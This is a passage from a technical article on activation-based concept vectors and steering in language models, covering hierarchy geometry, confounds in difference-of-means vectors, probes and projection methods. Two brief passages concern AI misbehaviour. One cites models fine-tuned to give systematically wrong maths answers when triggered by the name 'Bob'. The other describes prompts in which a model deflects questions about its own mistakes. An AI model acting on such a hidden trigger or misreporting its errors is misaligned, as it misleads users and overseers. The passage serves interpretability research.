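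Some evidence also suggests that models learn more than co-occurrence. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on child-directed speech, with separate tokens for things in the surroundings and for spoken words. It measured how much the presence of a thing helped a model predict the matching word. Early in training, this benefit followed how often the two tokens had appeared together, but later improvements no longer followed those counts.

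More measurements of angles won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same angles. A better test keeps the words fixed and changes what they describe:

- The dog frightened the girl. The girl felt
- The girl frightened the dog. The girl felt

Both texts contain the same words, so their averages of fixed word vectors are identical. If the projection onto a fear vector at "felt" is reliably higher in the first text across many such pairs, the vector carries information about who is afraid that these averages lack. The difference could still come from associations that include word order, so the test also needs an intervention. Adding a vector for the girl's fear should change what she does next in the generated text and how the model answers questions about her. If it only makes words like "dark" and "trembling" more likely, regardless of whom the sentence is about, the model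 uses the direction to represent fear as a topic rather than the girl's fear.

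## Concept geometry tested against known relations

Both sides of that dispute can accept the same angles partly because nobody knows how close fear ought to be to anger. For other concepts, definitions fix the relations in advance. Every dog is a mammal, for example, and every mammal is an animal. A researcher can build vectors for such concepts from a language model's activations and check whether their angles reproduce the known relations. She should also build vectors from simple word counts in the same texts. If those reproduce the relations just as well, the angles are no evidence that the model represents more than vocabulary.

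### Hierarchies of word categories

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives a prediction for categories such as animal and mammal. The paper works at the model's output and uses the causal inner product, so right angles here are measured after whitening the word vectors.

Let a be the vector for animal. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely relative to other words, but it shouldn't favour "dog" over "eagle". The odds between two words shift according to the difference between their dot products with a, so all animal words must have the same dot product with a. Park and colleagues scale a so that this shared value is |a|². The mammal vector m is easiest to picture as the average of the vectors for mammal words. Since mammals are animals, this average has the same dot product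 with a:

m·a = |a|², so (m − a)·a = 0

The mammal vector is therefore the whole animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it.

Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories. Each category had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For most categories, a vector fitted to 70% of the words gave the expected readings on the other 30%. Adding the vector that leads from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.1. It changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation across word pairs was about 1.2. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the vector that leads from parent to child was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, but not when they computed it with the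 ordinary dot product.

### Right angles from word lists and co-occurrence

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated parts of this analysis on cases where it should have failed. Words for joy landed near zero on the sadness axis instead of on its negative side. Categories filled with random objects and word vectors from an untrained model also gave right angles.

The fact that random directions tend to be perpendicular can't explain the result of the parent test. If m and a are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, then (m − a)·a is −|a|², and the cosine between m − a and a is −1/√2, or about −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosine was indeed far from 0.

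The word lists are a better explanation. Take six word vectors of length 1, all at right angles, and suppose a category contains the first three and a subcategory contains only the first. The parent's vector, the average of the three, has a dot product of 1/3 with both the child's vector and itself, so the refinement (the child's vector minus the parent's) is perpendicular to the parent's vector. (The critics use a similar example but add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which makes the dot product of the refinement and the parent's vector −2.) The result holds even for unrelated words, as long as the parent's list contains the child's.

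Park and colleagues also found cosines near 0 when they shuffled the word vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector for "France". They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The shuffled cosines fell to around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0. A fall of this size is expected, because the cosine works out at −0.24 when the word vectors are perpendicular and the child is half as large as its parent. The real cosines stayed near 0 because animal words share a component that appears in any large sample of them.

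That component could come from word co-occurrence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart assume that the association between two words depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet. In their fit, each extra step reduces the association to about 29% of its previous value. They prove that the main axes of the resulting word vectors split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. For example, one axis separates animals from plants, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They find this pattern in word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma 2B's stored word vectors.

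They also ran the parent test on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were close to 0 for true parents (though not exactly 0, even without noise) and far from 0 for shuffled ones. The curve doesn't encode which of two words is more general, because the number of steps between "dog" and "mammal" is the same in either direction. The researchers supply that information when they list the words that belong to each category. Near-perpendicular refinements are therefore real, but they aren't evidence of a special mechanism for representing that one thing is a kind of another.

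### Why a cosine cannot express inclusion

A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, such as the natural numbers, including 0, under addition. A group is a monoid in which every element also has an inverse, such as the integers under addition. Every group is a monoid, but not every monoid is a group. Cosine similarity cannot express this one-way relation, whatever inner product is used, because cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u).

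A measure that keeps the vectors' lengths can do it. Divide the dot product by the squared length of the second vector:

r(u → v) = u·v / |v|²

Suppose the vector for monoid is (1, 0) and the vector for group is (1, 1), where the second entry stands for having inverses. The cosine is 0.71 in either order, but r is 1 from group to monoid and 1/2 from monoid to group. The prediction for mammals and animals, m·a = |a|², likewise means that r from mammal to animal is 1. Since the dot product is the same in both orders, the two values of r differ only because the vectors have different lengths. For r to be larger from the specific concept to the general one, the specific concept must have the longer vector.

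A learned matrix can also map a child concept's vector to its parent's. This suits a one-way relation because the matrix need not map the parent's vector back to the child's. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fit such a matrix in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, mapping a child's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one. Their method can handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an instance of "baseball player", whereas Park and colleagues' method needs single-token words.

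### A bank of mathematical concepts

Gangloff used a ratio of this kind to test concept vectors for mathematical concepts, where definitions determine which concepts include others. The concept bank has 201 entries, including 101 structures (such as groups, metric spaces and trees), 35 techniques (such as proof by induction) and 18 instances (such as the integers). The rest are constructions, properties and theorems.

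The structures form an inclusion graph, in which arrows run from each structure to the next more general ones, such as from group to monoid. A structure's ancestors are all the structures reached by following arrows from it. The distance between two structures is the number of steps between them, ignoring the arrows' directions. Two structures are unrelated if neither is an ancestor of the other, though they may still be close, as compact spaces and connected spaces are.

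Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the texts for each concept, varying the subfield, difficulty and style. Gangloff told it not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts named it anyway. The concept vectors are centred and built from the activation at each text's last token.

The word-statistics baseline uses the same texts. It counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each text, leaves out words like "the" and "of", and gives more weight to terms that appear in few texts. It then compresses each text's counts to 512 numbers, so that texts on the same subject come out similar even if they share no terms. Gangloff built concept vectors from these numbers the same way as from the activations.

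### Vectors that track distance but not inclusion

The word counts separated concepts better than the activations did, scoring 0.98 against 0.72–0.79 across the middle and later layers of four models. Part of the gap comes from reading only the last token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the separation to 0.95–0.97. But averaging the tokens' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave 0.90–0.91, so much of this improvement also comes from vocabulary.

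For relations between structures, Gangloff computed the ratio r but replaced |v|² in the denominator by scoring each text on a vector built from the concept's other texts. This stops random variation between texts from inflating the length. In the middle of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average ratio from a structure to its ancestors was 0.42 at three steps, 0.34 at four and 0.26 at five. For unrelated structures at the same distances, it was 0.37, 0.22 and 0.18. The ratio fell with each added step in both groups, so the vectors reflect distance in the graph.

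The word-statistics ratios also fall with distance. After Gangloff regressed the models' ratios on them, what remained no longer fell with distance. The 32-billion-parameter model at layer 12 was an exception, because the word statistics explained almost nothing there. The angles therefore provide no evidence that the vectors contain more than vocabulary, though a model could represent closeness in a richer way that happens to give the same numbers.

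Gangloff then asked whether the vectors reflect inclusion as well as distance. The containment score compares a structure's ratio to an ancestor with the ratio between two unrelated structures at the same distance, at least three steps, and counts how often the ancestor wins. Matching the distance is essential. In another comparison that didn't match it, parents beat unrelated structures about 90% of the time, but parents are also much closer. The direction score is the share of ancestor pairs in which the ratio from the specific structure to the general one exceeds the ratio the other way. Chance is 0.5 for both. These are the results at layer 16, with 95% intervals, for 97 structures and 520 ancestor pairs:

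| Source of the vectors | Direction | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) |
| DeepSeek R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) |
| DeepSeek R1-Llama-8B | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) |
| DeepSeek R1-Qwen-32B | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |

Every interval includes chance. The direction score is slightly above 0.5 in all four models, but the models were all given the same texts, so the four results aren't independent. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a modest effect.

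The ratio could have shown which of two concepts is more general, but only if general concepts had shorter vectors. The length of a centred vector measures how unusual a concept's texts are compared with the rest of the bank, and there is no obvious reason for texts about monoids, the more general concept, to be more typical than texts about groups.

Several changes to the method barely affected the results. Two other layers gave similar scores, as expected, because the pattern of similarities between concepts barely changes from layer to layer (a correlation of 0.98–0.99). Using Wikipedia articles instead of the generated texts also left both scores near chance, as did estimating the vectors with Park and colleagues' method. With that method, the cosine between a parent and its child's refinement was about −0.67 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, close to the −0.71 for unrelated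 vectors.

Gangloff points out that these concepts, unlike the WordNet categories, have multi-token names and vectors computed from whole texts. The makeup of the data probably matters too, because WordNet's list for animal contains every word in its list for mammal, whereas Gangloff's texts for monoid don't include the texts for group. Some of the inclusion in Park and colleagues' parent vectors therefore comes from the word lists, while any inclusion in Gangloff's would have had to come from the model.

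Word counts also did as well as the vectors on the models' own reasoning. Gangloff had both DeepSeek Qwen models solve competition problems, then tested how well concept vectors and word statistics could detect the techniques each solution used. Concept vectors achieved a separation of 0.74–0.80, and word statistics 0.78–0.80. Even when a solution never named its technique, its other words indicated which one it used. For example, an induction proof usually contains "base case". After Gangloff regressed out the words, the vectors did no better than chance among problems from the same area of mathematics.

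### Adding up a definition

If the vectors followed the definitions, the step from monoid to group would resemble the step from semiring to ring, because both add inverses. This is like the "king" minus "man" plus "woman" analogy. Gangloff compared 21 such steps and found an average cosine of 0.03–0.06 between steps that add the same requirement, compared with 0.005–0.014 between steps that add different ones. Word statistics aligned the steps that add the same requirement better, with a cosine of 0.17.

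Noise explains only part of this. Gangloff puts the split-half reliability of a vector at about 0.70 in the middle layers, and subtracting two related vectors removes much of what they share but none of the noise. If a parent and child are as similar as these ratios suggest, two steps with identical true directions would still have a measured cosine of roughly 0.3, far above the observed values.

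Gangloff also tried to rebuild the vectors of 14 structures from the vectors of the concepts in their definitions. The best weighted sum explained about 20% of the squared length of a structure's vector. Sums of the same number of random concepts explained 12–17%.

### Which objects belong to a structure

These failures would be weak evidence about concept vectors if the models didn't know the mathematics. Gangloff tested whether they did using membership, a relation between an object and a structure that is one-sided, like inclusion. The hard cases are near misses, objects that belong to a structure's parent but not to the structure itself. For example, S₃, the group of the six ways to rearrange three things, is a group but not an abelian group, because the order of two rearrangements can change the result.

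Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements such as "ℤ is an abelian group" (ℤ is the integers) and "S₃ is not a field", and trained a linear probe to tell true from false at the last token. For each structure, the probe was trained only on statements about other structures, so it couldn't memorise the structure's members. It still ranked true statements above near misses about 85% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in the 32-billion-parameter one. The same probe trained on word counts scored 20%, well below chance.

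The probe might have succeeded by detecting which objects belong to many structures. To rule this out, Gangloff averaged away everything in the activations that depended on the structure, and a probe trained on the result fell to 41–43%. The models therefore represent, in a linearly readable form, whether a particular object belongs to a particular structure.

The concept vectors don't capture this. When Gangloff used them to separate a structure's members from other objects in the same area, the scores were between 0.44 and 0.67, no better than word statistics. "ℤ is not a field" scored about the same as "ℤ is a field". Texts about S₃ even scored higher on the abelian group vector than texts about ℤ. Gangloff's explanation is that concept vectors measure what a text is about. S₃ is the standard first example of a group that isn't abelian, so texts about it are largely about whether order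 matters. Texts about emotions rarely show the difference between being about a concept and expressing it, because a text about anger is usually also angry.

Another difference of means did much better. Gangloff asked the models questions of the form "Is ℤ a field?" and took the activation at the object's name. For each structure, the new vector was the mean activation over objects that belong to it minus the mean over objects in the same area that don't. The object being scored was always left out of these means. Separation was 0.82–0.89 on the questions and 0.73–0.89 on ordinary texts about the objects. A language model reads from left to right, so at the object's name it hasn't yet seen which structure the question is about. The vector must therefore reflect something the model already associates with the object.

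The original vectors therefore failed because of which texts Gangloff averaged, where in those texts the activations came from, and what the baseline was, not because averaging activations destroys this information. The new vector changes all three at once, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. Gangloff suggests building vectors with every combination of these choices to find out.

The new vector also doesn't fully capture membership. Gangloff compared six pairs of objects in which both belong to a structure's parent but only one belongs to the structure itself. For example, ℤ and S₃ are both groups, but only ℤ is abelian. On ordinary texts, the new vector got at most two of the six pairs right, the same as the original concept vectors. On statements about the same pairs, the probe got 66 to 68 of 72 comparisons right in the smaller model and all 72 in the larger. The new vector may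 therefore mostly distinguish broad kinds of object, such as number systems from groups of rearrangements, and miss the defining property.

The samples of six pairs, 14 definitions and 21 added requirements are small. The main texts came from a single 8-billion-parameter model. The Wikipedia articles gave the same results for inclusion but covered only 26 of the structures. None of the models studied has more than 32 billion parameters. The probe tested membership, not inclusion, so the study doesn't directly show that these models represent "every group is a monoid" in a form that a better concept vector could recover.

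## What a difference of means contains

Gangloff's two kinds of vector for a mathematical structure were both differences of means, but they detected different things. A difference of means includes every property that differs on average between the two sets of texts, even ones the researcher never considered. A little algebra shows how much of each property the vector contains.

### The concept, the confounds and the noise

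Suppose that a text's activation is a sum of four parts:

h = b + z c + t u + e

Here b is the same for every text. The number z is 1 if the text shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the shift in the activation that the concept causes. The number t is 1 if the text is about cooking and 0 if it isn't, and u is the shift that cooking causes. The last part, e, covers everything else about the text and averages zero.

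If cooking makes up a share p of the texts with the concept and a share q of the texts without it, the difference of means is

v = c + (p − q) u + (ē₁ − ē₀)

where ē₁ and ē₀ are the averages of e over the two sets. The vector is the concept's shift, plus the confound's shift multiplied by its imbalance, plus sampling noise. Each further confound adds another term like the second one. For properties that vary by degree, such as text length or word frequency, the imbalance is the difference between the two sets' averages. Collecting more texts in the same way shrinks the noise but not the imbalance.

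Suppose a concept shifts activations by a vector of length 1, and the topic of cooking shifts them by a vector of length 3 at right angles to the first. Cooking makes up 90% of the texts with the concept and 20% of the texts without it. Ignoring noise, the difference of means v is 1 along the concept shift and (0.9 − 0.2) × 3 = 2.1 along the topic shift, so its length is 2.33. Its cosine similarity is only 0.43 with the concept shift but 0.90 with the topic shift.

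If the researcher builds a vector for a second, unrelated concept from equally unbalanced texts, the two vectors are (1, 0, 2.1) and (0, 1, 2.1). Their cosine is 4.41/5.41, or 0.82, although the concepts are at right angles. If the imbalance is reversed for the second concept, the cosine is −0.82 and the concepts look like opposites. If cooking made up only 60% of one set and 40% of the other for both concepts, the cosine would still be 0.26. The common component that Gangloff found after subtracting non-mathematical texts is an extreme case, because mathematics made up all of one set and none of the other for every concept.

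The formula assumes that the concept shifts activations in the same way whatever the topic. Without that assumption, we can write μ₁ₖ and μ₀ₖ for the mean activations on texts about topic k with and without the concept, and the difference of means is exactly

v = Σ pₖ (μ₁ₖ − μ₀ₖ) + Σ (pₖ − qₖ) μ₀ₖ

Balancing the topics makes the second sum zero. The first sum is the concept's average shift within topics, so it still depends on which topics the researcher collected. If fear shifts activations one way in stories about war and another way in stories about exams, the fear vector is an average of the two shifts, weighted by each topic's share of the dataset.

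### Sampling noise and split-half cosine

Let τ² be the variance of e summed over all the entries of the activation. The noise in the mean of n texts then has an average squared length of τ²/n, and the noise in the difference between two such means has an average squared length of 2τ²/n. If the concept shift has length 1, τ² is 100 and each side has 50 texts, this average is 4, so the noise is typically twice as long as the shift.

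The researcher can't compare v with c, which she doesn't know, but she can build the vector twice from separate halves of her data and compare the results. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the dot product of the two vectors averages 1, while each has a squared length of about 1 + 2τ²/n. The expected split-half cosine is therefore about

1 / (1 + 2τ²/n)

where n is the number of texts per side in each half.

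| Texts per side in each half | Squared length of the noise | Cosine with the concept's shift | Split-half cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

These are averages, and the cosine from a single split can be far from them when a few directions hold most of the variance. With 50 texts per side and the variance spread evenly over 30 directions, the split-half cosine has a standard deviation of roughly 0.18, nearly as large as its average.

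Noise also lowers the cosine between vectors for different concepts. If r₁ is the cosine one would expect between two independent copies of the first vector, and r₂ is the same for the second, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ r₂)

Dividing the observed cosine between two concept vectors by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true cosine. A vector's split-half cosine, s, understates its reliability because each half uses only half the texts. The reliability of the full vector is r = 2s/(1 + s). For example, if two vectors each have a split-half cosine of 0.2, then r is 0.33 for both, and an observed cosine of 0.25 between them gives an estimated true cosine of 0.75.

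The correction works only if the noise in the two vectors is independent, which it isn't if the researcher subtracts the mean of the same neutral texts from both. With 50 texts in each set, the neutral mean adds the same noise to both vectors, with an average squared length of 2. The vectors for two unrelated concepts then have an expected cosine of 2/5, or 0.4, which is twice the cosine between two independently built vectors for the same concept. Using separate neutral texts for each vector solves the problem, and using a very large neutral set nearly solves it.

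A high split-half cosine also shows only that the vector is repeatable. A topic imbalance appears in both halves, so the confounded vector (1, 2.1) would have an expected split-half cosine of 5.41/9.41, or 0.57, with the same noise that gives the clean vector 0.20. Choosing between the two datasets by this measure would therefore favor the confounded one. Splitting the data by a suspected confound, such as by putting different topics in each half, is more informative.

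### Topic, speaker and label

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the texts into five topic groups. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its texts from a single group. Each steering vector was the mean activation for a concept minus the average of all the concepts' means. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the final score combined the three ratings.

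With the skewed data, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the vector's component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. This is a very direct test of the decomposition, because the only planned difference between the datasets was the mix of topics. However, the experiment covers only ten concepts, and real datasets don't come with a label for the topic that skews the vector.

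Speaker identity can be a confound in speech models. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) studied Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. For each of four emotions, Kuli subtracted the mean activation on neutral recordings from the mean on recordings of that emotion, using ten speakers. The cosines between different emotions' vectors fell by roughly a third when Kuli built the two vectors from separate groups of five speakers, and Kuli attributes that third to shared speaker identity.

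The confound is probably subtler than that phrase suggests. The same speakers made the neutral recordings, so subtracting the neutral mean should mostly remove whatever is constant about a speaker's voice. It would not remove the way a speaker's voice changes with any strong emotion, so that change would be part of every emotion vector built from that speaker. Some of the fall may also come from having fewer recordings per vector, or from no longer subtracting the same neutral mean.

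The cosine between different speakers' vectors for the same emotion also sets a ceiling for the cosines between different emotions. Anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across speakers and 0.60 with surprise. Happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. After correction for the ceiling, the cosines of anger and happiness with surprise are both above 0.9, so the vectors barely distinguish either emotion from surprise. Sadness was clearly separate, because its cosine with its nearest neighbour was 0.58 lower than its cosine with itself.

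In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026), the confound is the answer itself. A small Llama model had to say whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). It answered "entailment" almost every time, even for "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation on its failures from the mean on its successes. When they added this vector on contradiction problems only, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, which looked like a repair of the model's reasoning.

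They then added the same vector on problems whose correct answer was "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of the 500 problems. Adding the vector only at the token where the model writes its answer produced the full improvement on contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning produced none. Raising the probability score of the word "contradiction" by a constant amount had the same effects as adding the vector. These results suggest that the vector mainly changes which answer the model writes.

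In the decomposition, the answer word has an imbalance of 1, because every success on a contradiction problem ends in "contradiction" and every failure ends in "entailment". The data therefore can't separate better reasoning from a preference for one word, however many examples there are. Yuan and Vlachos didn't measure the vector's cosine with the direction for the answer word. Their paper also describes the two sets inconsistently. The appendix says both contained contradiction problems, but the main text says the successes were almost all entailment problems. The results fit the appendix better, since a vector built the other way should favour "entailment". It's also unclear whether a weaker push would have avoided the damage. The text says no strength did, but a table shows perfect accuracy on the full mixture of problems at several lower strengths.

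### Probes, discriminants and principal components

Since a difference of means absorbs confounds so readily, it's natural to look for a better estimator. The main alternatives answer different questions.

EleutherAI, a research group, points out that the difference of means is the slope in an ordinary regression that predicts the activation from the label. It estimates how much the activation changes, on average, when the label changes from 0 to 1. A logistic probe goes the other way, choosing weights that predict the label's probability from the activation as accurately as possible. A linear discriminant also predicts the label, using the weights

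w = Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is now the covariance of activations within each set. It takes the difference of means and reduces its weight in directions where activations vary a lot anyway. The first principal component ignores the labels altogether.

We can calculate what each would give in the cooking example with unlimited texts. We assume that the remaining variance of 100 is spread evenly over 1,000 directions and that the two sets are the same size. In the balanced version, cooking makes up 55% of each set.

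| Method | Cosine with concept, unbalanced | Cosine with topic, unbalanced | Cosine with concept, balanced | Cosine with topic, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.99 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic probe | about 0.99 | about 0.12 | 1 | 0 |
| First principal component | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |

The two classifiers almost ignore the topic because it varies within each set, which makes it an unreliable guide to the concept. The first principal component follows the topic because the topic causes the most variation, and balancing makes it worse. (In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, a vector from the first principal component did about as much damage as the difference of means, reducing accuracy on entailment problems to 44.2%.)

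With realistic amounts of data, the classifiers lose much of this advantage. Since Σ is hard to estimate, researchers usually add a constant to its diagonal before inverting it. The larger the constant, the closer the linear discriminant comes to the difference of means. Similarly, if a logistic probe starts from zero weights and the sets are equal in size, the first training step points exactly along the difference of means, and a strong penalty on large weights keeps the result close to it.

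Logistic regression and the difference of means often give similar directions in practice. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared them on 50 paired scenarios for each of two traits, honesty and compassion. For compassion, the cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen. They suggest that the honest and dishonest activations overlap more in Qwen, so the classifier has to use a direction further from the difference of means to separate them. Agreement between two methods on the same texts is weak evidence that either is right, because a confound present in every pair would affect both.

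A perfect classifier can also point well away from the concept's shift. Suppose the concept moves activations by (1, 0) and the topic moves them by (3, 1). With balanced topics, the difference of means is exactly (1, 0). The best classifier is (1, −3), because its dot product is 3 − 3 = 0 with the topic's shift and 1 with the concept's shift. It classifies the concept perfectly, but its cosine with the concept's shift is only 0.32. The second number in an activation carries no information about the concept, and the classifier uses it only to subtract the topic from the first. Adding (1, −3) to an activation adds the concept's shift ten times and subtracts the topic's shift three times, so it would be a poor way to change the concept alone.

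A difference of means can also have the reverse problem and miss information that a classifier can use. In Moshi, the mean shifts for anger, happiness and surprise are nearly the same. Yet at one of the steered layers, logistic probes distinguished the three emotions with 68% accuracy on speakers they hadn't been trained on, where chance is 33%.

### Why a confounded vector can still steer

In her argument for the difference of means, published by EleutherAI, Nora Belrose supposes that later layers measure some concept with a linear function, β·h plus a constant. The researcher doesn't know β, and the model's concept may not quite match the researcher's. Belrose's only other assumption is that this function predicts the researcher's labels better than the best constant guess would.

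It follows that β·v is positive. If it weren't, the reading would on average be no higher for texts with the concept than for texts without it. For the usual convex loss functions, replacing every reading with the overall average would then do at least as well, so the reading couldn't beat a constant guess. Adding v therefore raises any reading that beats a constant guess. Only the direction of v guarantees this, because for any vector that points in a different direction, some reading beats a constant guess but falls when one adds that vector.

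Belrose's argument is a good reason to start with a difference of means when little is known about how a model uses a concept. But it guarantees only the sign of the effect, and the effect may be tiny. The argument also applies to confounds. In the cooking example, the topic predicts the labels better than a constant guess does, so adding v must also increase the model's representation of the topic. Adding v raises the concept by one unit and moves the activation 2.1 units along the topic direction. The argument therefore explains both why a badly confounded vector may still increase the concept and why it changes other things too.

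The difference of means may also read concepts more reliably from unfamiliar texts, though Belrose's argument doesn't explain why. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on maths problems whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Simple probes could still recover the correct answer from the activations, even on problems harder than those in the probes' training data. EleutherAI cites this study as evidence that difference-of-means readings remain particularly reliable when the data change, but leaves the reason open.

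### Pairing, balancing and projection

The decomposition suggests two ways to remove a confound: make its imbalance zero before computing the vector, or remove its direction afterwards.

Pairing gives each text with the concept a partner that matches it in other respects, such as the same question with a different answer. Any property that matches within every pair cancels, even if the researcher never thought of it. Much of the noise also cancels. If the unexplained parts of two partners' activations have a correlation of 0.9, the squared length of the noise falls by a factor of ten, so 50 pairs give as precise an estimate as 500 unpaired texts per side.

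Herbster and colleagues built their honesty vector from pairs of prompts. In each scenario, the model had made a specific mistake and a user asked about it. The two prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The vector could in principle represent that instruction rather than honesty, but steering with it also worked on quite different material. A version that intervened only on tokens with a low honesty reading raised Llama's score on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2%.

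Pairing can't remove a property that differs in the same way in every pair. The answer word is such a property if every success ends in "contradiction" and its matching failure ends in "entailment". One solution is to vary the answer format, so that "yes" means contradiction in half of the prompts and entailment in the other half.

Balancing matches the sets as a whole instead of text by text. It requires a label for each confound and usually means discarding data. Suppose the cooking example has 500 texts per side, and 450 of those with the concept and 100 of those without it are about cooking. To match the sets, the researcher can keep 100 cooking texts and 50 others on each side, or 150 of the original 500. Having fewer texts makes the vector noisier, but with a total variance of 100, its cosine with the concept still rises from about 0.41 to 0.65. Weighting the texts instead of discarding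 them usually wastes less data.

Projection keeps all the texts and deletes the vector's component along the confound's direction. It worked in the planted-topic experiment, where the researchers knew the topic labels. It's less reliable when the researcher estimates the topic direction from the same unbalanced texts. In the example, 82% of cooking texts and 11% of other texts show the concept, so the difference of means for cooking, (0.71, 3), includes part of the concept. Projecting this direction out of v leaves (0.48, −0.11). Its cosine with the concept is now 0.97, but the projection also deleted about half of the concept's shift. Regressing the activations on both labels at once, as in the word-frequency example, gives the correct answer, (1, 0). Regression doesn't work if the concept and the confound always occur together.

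A related method subtracts the estimated topic shift from each cooking text's activation, so that no linear classifier can detect the topic. EleutherAI warns that this can backfire because the edit depends on the topic label and leaves traces that a nonlinear classifier can detect. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained on the edited data often recovered the deleted property better than networks trained on the original data. This makes little difference to a vector computed from means, but it matters if someone uses a neural network to check whether the topic is gone.

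Xenos and colleagues propose a projection that doesn't need topic labels. It uses texts for many concepts and keeps only the directions in which the target concept's activations lie far from the overall mean and the other concepts' activations, on average, don't. In the planted-topic experiment, this reduced the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543. Five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and performance declined slightly with 50, perhaps because some of them were related to the target. The method also beat the plain difference of means on AxBench in all three models tested. Part of that lead comes from tuning two extra settings separately for each concept, though the method still did better when it used a single fixed setting.

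As with word frequency, projection deletes any part of the concept that lies along the confound's direction. If a concept's shift has a cosine of 0.6 with the topic direction, projection removes 36% of the shift's squared length, even if the topic direction is known exactly. Fear and danger may well overlap like this, as may anger and surprise, which both involve high arousal.

Kuli tested this on Moshi by removing some or all of the component that the four emotion vectors had most in common, then rescaling each vector to its usual strength. With the original anger vector, an emotion classifier gave the steered speech an average probability of 0.184 for anger. Removing half of the shared component raised this to 0.288, but removing all of it reduced the probability to 0.016. Kuli concludes that the shared component carries much of what makes speech sound angry. The rescaling may also have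 contributed, because the anger vector keeps less than half its length after full removal, and restoring the length magnifies any noise in what is left. Of the amounts Kuli tried, removing half worked best for anger, three quarters for happiness, all for sadness and none for surprise. Kuli had to find these amounts by steering with each version and scoring the speech, because the vectors' cosines alone didn't reveal them.

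## When one direction is enough

Subtracting one mean from another always gives a vector, even when the individual texts differ in unrelated ways. With paired texts, a researcher can check for this, because the steering vector is the average of the pairs' individual differences. Here are two small datasets with the same average:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (1, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (5, 3), (5, −3), (−1, 4), (−1, −4) |
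| Steering vector | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cosines with the steering vector | 1, 1, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.86, −0.24, −0.24 |
| Mean cosine | 0.95 | 0.31 |

Directional agreement is the mean cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In dataset A, adding (2, 0) to a text without the concept moves it roughly to its partner's position. In dataset B, adding the same vector moves two of the four texts the wrong way along the first axis.

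Differences that disagree also partly cancel, which makes the steering vector shorter. If every difference has length L and s is their mean, the average dot product of a difference with s is |s|², so

directional agreement = |s|² / (L |s|) = |s| / L

For 250 differences in unrelated directions, this is typically about 1/√250, or 0.06.

Agreement depends on how the researcher pairs the texts, but the mean difference doesn't. Suppose the activations are (2, 5) and (2, −5) with the concept and (0, 5) and (0, −5) without it. Pairing them in that order gives a difference of (2, 0) both times, so the agreement is 1. If the researcher swaps the partners, the differences are (2, 10) and (2, −10), which have the same mean but an agreement of 0.20.

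The mean of many activation differences can be estimated precisely even when the individual differences point in very different directions. In most of the 36 datasets Braun studied, a steering vector computed from 100 random pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500. A high cosine between vectors from two halves of a dataset therefore doesn't show that the vectors fit individual texts.

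### Behaviours that resist steering

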